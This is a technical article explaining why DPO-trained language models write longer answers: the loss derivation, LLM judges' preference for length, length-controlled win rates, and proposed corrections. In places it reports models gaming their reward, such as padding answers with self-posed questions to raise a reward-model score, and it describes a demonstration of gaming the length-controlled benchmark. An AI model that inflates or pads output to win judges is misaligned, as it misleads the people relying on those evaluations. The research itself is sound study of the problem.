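# Length exploitation in direct preference optimization, and the methods that correct for length

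## How DPO trains a model on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked the better answer in each pair. The training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. As a side effect, models trained with DPO often write much longer answers than those they learned from. Researchers have proposed several corrections, most of which change a term or two in the DPO loss.

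Lambert recounts in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that DPO spread in the autumn of 2023, once developers had found suitable data and settings for it. It remains in use. The open model Olmo 3 (November 2025) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) both went through a DPO stage, and Liquid AI's LFM2 used a variant that corrects for length. Lambert judges that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

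### Tokens, preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

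Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, the literature's term for the model as a probability distribution over answers. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −0.7 − 1.6 − 2.3 = −4.6.

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model good answers and raises their log-probability. Preference training comes next and requires preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, contains 170,000 dialogues that each end in two answers and a human's choice between them. According to Lambert, a strong model makes this choice in most current DPO work.

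To learn from such choices, one needs an assumption about how they come about. DPO takes over the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

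Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. This is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that human preferences are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and that annotators differ in ways that pairwise choices cannot reveal. Each answer also gets only one score, so if annotators prefer longer answers, that score combines their preference for length with their preference for accuracy.

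### From reward maximization to the DPO loss

RLHF uses the pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to them, then train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their distributions move apart. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring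 answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which DPO takes from earlier work. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimization of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms merge into a single one, $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one. What remains to minimize is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot influence. A KL divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

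$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The formula is of little direct use, since the partition function $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues therefore read it in the other direction and solved for the reward:

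$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, and in the subtraction the term cancels. All that remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and to maximize the probability of the choices the annotators made. That gives the DPO loss:

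$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

An answer's log-ratio, $h_\theta$, is the logarithm of the policy's probability for that answer minus the logarithm of the reference model's. The log-ratio times $\beta$ is the answer's implicit reward, the score that DPO in effect gives it without a separate reward model. The margin $m$, the expression inside $\sigma$, is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for one pair is then $-\log \sigma(m)$. Computing it requires the log-probability of each answer under each model, four values in total, but neither model has to generate new text.

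The derivation treats a whole answer as a single choice, but the model chooses one token at a time. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and Park, 2024) points out this mismatch and shows that DPO can also be derived at the level of tokens.

### What a training step changes

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each pair pushes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

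Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. A single weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, multiplies both parts. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of $0.5\beta$. The weight falls to about $0.12\beta$ when a pair's margin reaches 2. A pair that the model ranks wrongly, with a margin of −2, has a weight of about $0.88\beta$. In the original DPO experiments, the model could degenerate without this weighting.

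The loss depends only on the margin, so the chosen answer can become less probable during training as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Lambert shows this happening in a training run of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model.

Beta also restrains the policy less than the derivation suggests. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but Raheja and Pochhi note that the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy, so the loss does not measure whether a partly trained model has begun to write answers far longer than any in the data.

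### Length exploitation

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the problem in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They called it length exploitation, meaning an increase in answer length that training rewards even though quality does not improve.

Length exploitation also occurred in RLHF before DPO existed, and reports of it go back to 2020. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The models' average answer to a set of open-ended questions grew from 100 tokens to 230.

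A longer answer is not necessarily worse, since a proof needs its steps and instructions need their warnings. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate goal because longer answers may contain more information. One of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate length from content. They replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On the same questions, a simulated panel of annotators preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave only 48%, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Training for length had therefore changed the content too, and the simulated annotators were not judging by length alone.

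### Measuring length and quality

Length is easy to measure. Researchers run the model on a fixed set of prompts and average the number of tokens in its answers. Most work on DPO measures quality by win rate. The model under test and a baseline both answer the same prompts, a judge compares the answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested model's answer. The judge is usually another language model, because human judges are slow and expensive.

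Language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers. "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", the paper that introduced DPO, reports this bias in its experiments. When asked which of two summaries of a forum post was better, GPT-4 picked DPO's over PPO's in 47% of cases, while human raters picked DPO's in 58%. GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When the question also asked which summary was more concise, GPT-4 picked DPO's in 54% of cases.

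The most common benchmark in this literature is AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. A model that matches the baseline scores 50%.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily one can move this number. They told the same models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and changed nothing else. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ran from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the result would have been had both answers been equally long. A logistic regression first predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

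$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta \mathrm{len}}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta \mathrm{len})}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the model and the baseline, $\Delta\mathrm{len}$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $\gamma_x$ captures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so that each further stretch of text counts for less. After fitting the regression, one sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining predictions over the instructions. The correction removes much of the sensitivity to length, though not all of it:

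| Model | Raw win rate, concise prompt to verbose prompt | Length-controlled win rate, concise prompt to verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A DPO-trained Mistral model from the company Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The new ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07). Research on DPO still uses both rates. For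 example, *SP^2DPO* (2026), which presents a variant that sets beta separately for each pair, reports them side by side. When the raw rate rises along with length but the controlled rate doesn't change, the judge is most likely favoring longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues tested the controlled rate only on fairly simple English instructions with one judge prompt, and it doesn't correct for a judge's other biases. It can also be gamed. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The edited answers had a raw rate of 3.7% but a controlled rate of 25.9%. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the bias toward verbose answers differs between model families, so a correction fitted to one judge may not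 suit another.

People also prefer longer answers, which is a harder problem. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, the bias toward longer responses was 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for human judges. Some of that human preference may be sound, because more informative answers are usually longer (*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, 2026). The regression cannot separate a preference for more information from a preference for length itself. If a model wins mainly on the instructions where it wrote more, and wins there because it covered more, the regression attributes part of that success to length and the controlled win rate excludes it.

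## How much longer DPO makes answers, and how far beyond its data

Park and colleagues trained models on two sets of human preferences in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On average, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

### Answer length after DPO

One of the datasets was Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The other, Reddit TL;DR, pairs forum posts with short summaries that human evaluators compared. In both, the gap between chosen and rejected answers is small, especially next to the ordinary variation in length:

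| Dataset | Chosen answers, mean tokens | Rejected answers, mean tokens | Gap | Standard deviation, chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 79.6 | 75.7 | 3.9 (5%) | 74.0 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 2.7 (8%) | 13.9 |

Park and colleagues started with the open model Pythia 2.8B. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO with a beta of 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05 and sampled each trained model's answers to 256 held-out prompts. On both datasets, the average answer was much longer than either the chosen or the rejected answers, and many answers had lengths that hardly occur in the data.

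A smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model and, as expected, gave longer answers. But distance from the reference model does not determine length. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss (now known as R-DPO), models with a small beta wrote answers about as short as those of standard DPO models with a beta of 0.5, even though their KL divergence from the reference model was higher.

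In one sample dialogue, a user who has couches and beds to move asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The fine-tuned model answers "No." The DPO model writes more than a hundred words. It suggests buying the driver's manual on Amazon, recommends renting as better for the environment, and ends with a remark about plastic packaging. Park and colleagues picked this sample as a case where R-DPO did well and the other two models did not, so it may not be typical.

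Other researchers found different amounts of growth. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same Pythia model on the same two datasets. Their DPO model averaged 250 tokens on the dialogues, about three times the length of a chosen answer, and 54 on the summaries, about 1.4 times. Singhal and colleagues had already reported a few DPO runs in an appendix to their work on PPO. Average length rose from 59 to 68 tokens on one dataset, from 203 to 248 on another and from 100 to 164 on a third. On the third, a set of open-ended questions, their PPO model reached 230 tokens, so DPO lengthened answers by about half as much as PPO did.

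### How length grows during training

Much of the growth happens early. Park and colleagues followed one run on the dialogues, with a beta of 0.1, for two epochs (two passes through the data). Within the first tenth of the first epoch, the average answer was almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, had peaked. With further training, the answers kept getting longer and the policy kept moving away from the reference model.

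Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) point out in *Style-Debiased DPO* that DPO responds from the first gradient step to any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected answers, so an early effect on length is plausible. This effect may also explain why performance on the same dialogues peaked within a few hundred training steps in the original DPO experiments. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO first learns to write more, which immediately scores well with a judge that favors length, and then fails to learn subtler qualities. A second run with the length penalty supports their reading. Its answers grew little, and its win rate rose steadily through both epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than the standard run, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

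Length is probably only part of the explanation, however. Three of the same four authors contributed to a larger study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of beta. They tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic function of the margin with a squared error and a hinge function, respectively.

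With all three losses, the win rate tended to rise and then fall as the policy moved away from the reference model, a pattern known as over-optimization, though the largest IPO model showed little or none of it. Runs that were allowed to move further from the reference model reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the data. The length penalty did not prevent the decline in DPO and may have made it worse, which suggests that length alone did not cause the early peak.

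### The implicit reward on a model's own answers

A gap of a few tokens in the data does not obviously explain why answers double in length. In RLHF, the usual explanation is that the reward model scores long answers too highly when they are unlike those it was trained on, and the policy learns to write them. This does not seem to apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, but Park and colleagues tested whether something similar happens.

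Park and colleagues compared the implicit reward with answer length in models trained with a beta of 0.1, first on answers from the preference dataset and then on answers the policy generated. On the dataset's answers the correlation was weak or absent, and a strong length penalty even made it negative. On the generated answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. They concluded that DPO extrapolates. The preference pairs constrain the implicit reward only on answers similar to those in the data. On the policy's own answers, many of them longer, nothing constrains the reward directly, and it increases with length.

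Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, also found a much stronger length bias in a DPO-trained model's rankings than in its training data. To build preference pairs for a second round of DPO, they sampled several answers per prompt from a model that had been through one round and ranked them by its implicit reward. The highest-ranked answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-ranked one. The first round's data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with answers from several models and ratings by GPT-4. They found almost no length bias in that dataset.

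Neither result proves that a learned preference for length causes the long answers. The implicit reward is a function of the policy, so it is not independent evidence about why the policy behaves as it does. The choice of answers also matters. When the policy itself writes them, the expected log-ratio of each token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

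An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so on the policy's own answers it tends to grow with length, whatever the policy has learned. Suppose DPO had only made a model more polite. Its longer answers would contain more polite phrases, so they would tend to have higher implicit rewards. This reasoning does not apply to the dataset's answers, which the policy did not write. We should therefore expect some difference between the two sets in how implicit reward relates to length, even if the policy has learned no preference for length.

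The runs with a length penalty give another reason for caution. Their implicit reward also rose with length on generated answers, yet their answers stayed much closer in length to the fine-tuned model's, so this correlation is evidently not enough to make a model verbose. A more direct test would compare the implicit rewards of answers with the same content but different lengths.

In the scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression for different model sizes. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more when a larger beta kept the policy close to the reference model. The regression measures how much of the reward's variation goes with length, not how long the answers are, so this result is compatible with the finding that a small beta gives the longest answers. Rafailov and colleagues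 hypothesize that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. A model with more freedom may lengthen its answers further but also change in many other ways.

### Why the loss allows extrapolation

The DPO loss compares only the answers in its preference pairs, so different policies can fit those comparisons equally well. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers, A, B and C. Annotators compare A and B twice and prefer each once. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes the loss, whether it gives them 50% each or gives nearly all the probability to C, which no annotator has seen.

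A real prompt has a vast number of possible answers, and preference data covers a tiny fraction of them. To see where training moves probability, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy and differing results, as expected if the loss has many solutions.

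A theoretical argument by Rafailov and colleagues could help to explain why a small beta leads to longer answers. In the token-level derivation of DPO, the value of an unfinished answer depends on all its possible continuations, including those that never occur in the data. With a small beta, this value approaches that of the highest-valued continuation, so a single overrated continuation can make the value of the unfinished answer too high. Rafailov and colleagues did not test this argument separately.

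None of this explains why the unseen answers should be *long*. One reason, covered in the next section, is that DPO sums the reward over tokens. Another may be the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces when it stops writing. This token's log-probability is part of the answer's, so training that makes an answer less likely can also make the model less likely to stop.

Yamamoto and Kawahara encountered an extreme form of this problem with a variant of DPO that reverses the preference in pairs where the rejected answer is factually correct, so training lowers the probability of many originally chosen answers. Their model repeated itself endlessly unless they excluded the end-of-sequence token from the calculation. Standard DPO raises the probability of chosen answers, including their end-of-sequence tokens, relative to rejected ones, so the effect there is probably weaker.

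### Differences between starting models

DPO does not lengthen every model's answers. Lu and colleagues used it to train two larger models on UltraFeedback, then measured the length of the models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 instructions. Answers from Tulu2-13B, which had previously had only supervised fine-tuning, grew from 262 to 372 tokens. Answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 421 to 422. Lu and colleagues think Llama's length was stable because Meta had already trained it with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO.

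There are other possible reasons. Llama's answers were longer at the start than Tulu2's were at the end, so there may have been little to gain from lengthening them. DPO may also have changed Llama's open-ended answers very little, since its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 22.6% to 23.3%, while Tulu2's doubled from 5.1% to 10.7%.

Small models do not always double the length of their answers either. In an appendix, Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model about as large as their Pythia model, on UltraFeedback. Its answers grew from 252 to 276 tokens, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.92 to 6.48. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions, and a model grades the answers out of 10.

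Recent measurements vary just as widely. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B for Russian-speaking corporate users. On a set of difficult Russian prompts, DPO increased the average answer from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens and the win rate from 74.9% to 85.1%. When they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning and used the reward model's score as the only signal, the model padded its answers by adding further questions and answering them. With a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty, it reached a win rate of 86.0% with answers averaging 1,220 tokens, so a high win rate on these prompts did not require the 676 tokens that DPO added.

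*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that DPO shortened answers rather than lengthening them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts. A supervised fine-tuned model's answers fell from 1,254 to 921 tokens, while its win rate rose from 9.9% to 38.5%. An instruction-tuned model's answers fell from 580 to 533 tokens, while its win rate rose from 37.6% to 54.0%.

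| Starting model | Prompts | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B | AlpacaEval 2 | 262 | 372 | +42% | Lu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 421 | 422 | 0% | Lu and colleagues |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | MT-Bench | 252 | 276 | +9% | Park and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Russian Arena-Hard | 1,388 | 2,064 | +49% | Tsymboi and colleagues |
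| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Company's own prompts | 308 | 384 | +25% | Tsymboi and colleagues |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | Arena-Hard | 1,254 | 921 | −27% | *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* |
| Instruction-tuned model | Arena-Hard | 580 | 533 | −8% | *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* |

Earlier preference training cannot fully explain this spread. Qwen3-8B was also a finished assistant before Tsymboi and colleagues fine-tuned it, and DPO still made its answers much longer. Their fine-tuning may have made its answer length less stable, since it had already lengthened the answers from 1,116 to 1,388 tokens. The studies differ in model family, prompts and training settings, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the starting model.

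The preference data also differ, and some newer datasets have a far larger length gap than the two that Park and colleagues used. In one set of pairs in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), where Qwen3 models wrote both answers, the chosen answer is longer in 82% of cases. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports a length bias in its unfiltered preference data. Controlling for length during DPO made the model's answers substantially shorter but lowered its performance somewhat.

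### Repeated rounds of DPO

Developers often run DPO in several rounds. In the simplest form of iterative DPO, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next round. Each round therefore limits the policy's distance only from the previous round's model, not from the original one, which weakens the restraint on length. When Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B this way, its answers reached 400 tokens, up from 372 under ordinary DPO. The raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 12.2%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 15.0% to 14.2%. The extra length seems to have raised the raw win rate without improving the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct again behaved differently, and its answers shortened slightly to 403 tokens.

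Most iterative methods also create new preference data for each round. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranks them to form preference pairs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, applied this procedure to a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers to AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,376 characters. After three rounds without a length penalty, its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, almost three times as long as GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning in these longer answers.

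After the third round, the model had a raw win rate of 57.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and a length-controlled rate of 45.5%. A single round of DPO had given about 30% on both measures, so the further rounds apparently did more than lengthen the answers. On Arena-Hard, however, the win rate fell from 22.1% after a single round to 18.1%.

Training on a model's own answers can increase length even in a single round. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback prompts and varied who had written the answers. The trained model's responses on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,623 characters with the dataset's answers, which came from other models, and 2,198 with answers from the Mistral model itself. The same reward model ranked the answers in both cases. The raw win rate rose by 8.8 percentage points and the length-controlled rate by only 2.9.

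Shen and colleagues point out that two answers from the same model are often very similar. They hypothesize that forcing DPO to separate such answers produces excessively large gradients, which lead to long, less informative text. The ranking could also be responsible, since length may be one of the few clear differences between similar answers. Chen and colleagues describe how a preference for longer answers would build up over several rounds. Longer answers would rank higher, training would make them more likely, and the next round's candidates would be longer from the start.

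## Why a reward summed over tokens depends on length

Lu and colleagues argue that verbosity comes partly from long answers in the training data and partly from the DPO loss, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and a longer answer has more tokens to sum. The sum makes the reward depend on length, but whether it favors long answers depends on whether training has raised or lowered their probability.

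### The implicit reward as a sum over tokens

Since an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, the implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \beta\,|y|\,a(y)$$

where $a(y)$ is the average log-ratio per token.

Suppose a chosen answer has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and beta is 0.1. Every token in both answers has a log-ratio of 0.05, so the policy gives it about 5% more probability than the reference model does. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 400 × 0.05 = 2.0 and 0.1 × 200 × 0.05 = 1.0, so the margin is +1.0. If the annotator had preferred the shorter answer instead, the margin would be −1.0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator's choice has a probability of 73% in the first case and 27% in the second, even though every token has the same log-ratio in both. For the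 second margin to reach zero, the short answer's tokens would need a log-ratio of 0.10, twice that of the long answer's tokens.

The sum is a correct measure of probability because small changes to the tokens' probabilities compound. In the example, the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to write the 200-token answer, and about 485 million times as likely to write the 400-token one. Using the sum to measure quality is a problem because, when two answers differ in length, the gap between their summed rewards partly reflects length. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, gives this reason for replacing the sum with an average.

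Real log-ratios vary more from token to token than those in the example. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, a small set of outlier tokens accounts for a significant part of the change in an answer's likelihood. If most of an answer's reward comes from a few tokens, an answer twice as long won't necessarily have twice the reward.

### When training lowers the probability of both answers

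Lu and colleagues hold that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is the longer one and underestimates it when the chosen answer is the shorter one. This is what happens in the example, but it requires a positive log-ratio. Splitting the margin into two parts makes the condition visible:

$$m = \beta\Big[\underbrace{\bar a\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)}_{\text{difference in length}} + \underbrace{\bar L\,\big(a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big)}_{\text{difference per token}}\Big]$$

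Here $\bar a$ is the mean of the two answers' per-token log-ratios and $\bar L$ is the mean of their lengths. The split is exact. When the chosen answer is longer, the length term raises the margin if $\bar a$ is positive, lowers it if $\bar a$ is negative, and has no effect if $\bar a$ is zero.

| Log-ratio per token, chosen and rejected | Margin if the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200 | Margin if the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 400 |
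|---|---|---|
| +0.05 and +0.05 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| −0.05 and −0.05 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| +0.05 and −0.05 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| −0.02 and −0.08 | +0.8 | +2.8 |

Every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so inflated rewards cannot cause the first updates. Such rewards could build up soon afterwards, but Park and colleagues found that much of the lengthening happens early in training.

Later in training, the log-ratios are often negative. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) list DPO's tendency to lower the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected answers as a known observation. They reproduced it in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers. The chosen answers gained probability at first and then lost it, while two answers that appeared in no preference pair became more likely. The decline can persist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex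 f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers whose probability fell during the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three.

This fall is called likelihood displacement. The main explanation is that the two answers in a pair are similar, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of similar text, including the chosen answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves a version of this claim in terms of the model's internal representations of the two answers, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) also cites their similarity in meaning as a cause.

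The last row of the table resembles this situation. Both answers have lost probability, but the rejected answer has lost more, so the margin is positive and DPO has learned the preference. The margin is much larger when the chosen answer is the shorter one, which is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues describe.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the opposite claim, that the plain sum can bias the loss toward shorter answers, because every token's log-probability is zero or negative. Longer answers do have lower total log-probabilities, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which is also lower for longer answers. If the policy gives the 400-token answer a log-probability of −400 and the reference model gives it −420, the log-ratio is +20. The claim would fit a loss that summed log-probabilities without a reference model. In DPO, a longer answer is at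 a disadvantage only when its log-ratio is negative.

### Which pairs drive the updates

Lu and colleagues go on to argue that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient and so make the model verbose. Written out over tokens, the update from a single pair has the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big)$$

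Length affects this formula through the margin $m$ and through the number of terms in each sum. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair with an inflated margin of +1.0 has a weight of 0.27, while a pair with a margin of −1.0 has a weight of 0.73. Each token of a 400-token answer gets the same weight as each token of a 200-token answer to the same prompt, so the longer answer contributes twice as many equally weighted terms.

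Multiplying the number of tokens by the weight gives a rough idea of the combined effect on the example:

| Log-ratio per token | Longer answer | Weight | Upward push on the chosen answer | Downward push on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | Chosen | 0.50 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 (start of training) | Rejected | 0.50 | 100 | 200 |
| +0.05 | Chosen | 0.27 | 108 | 54 |
| +0.05 | Rejected | 0.73 | 146 | 292 |
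| −0.05 | Chosen | 0.73 | 292 | 146 |
| −0.05 | Rejected | 0.27 | 54 | 108 |

The products somewhat overstate the effect of length, because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. If the token gradients are equal in size, doubling the number of tokens doubles the size of their sum when the gradients all point the same way, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 when their directions are unrelated.

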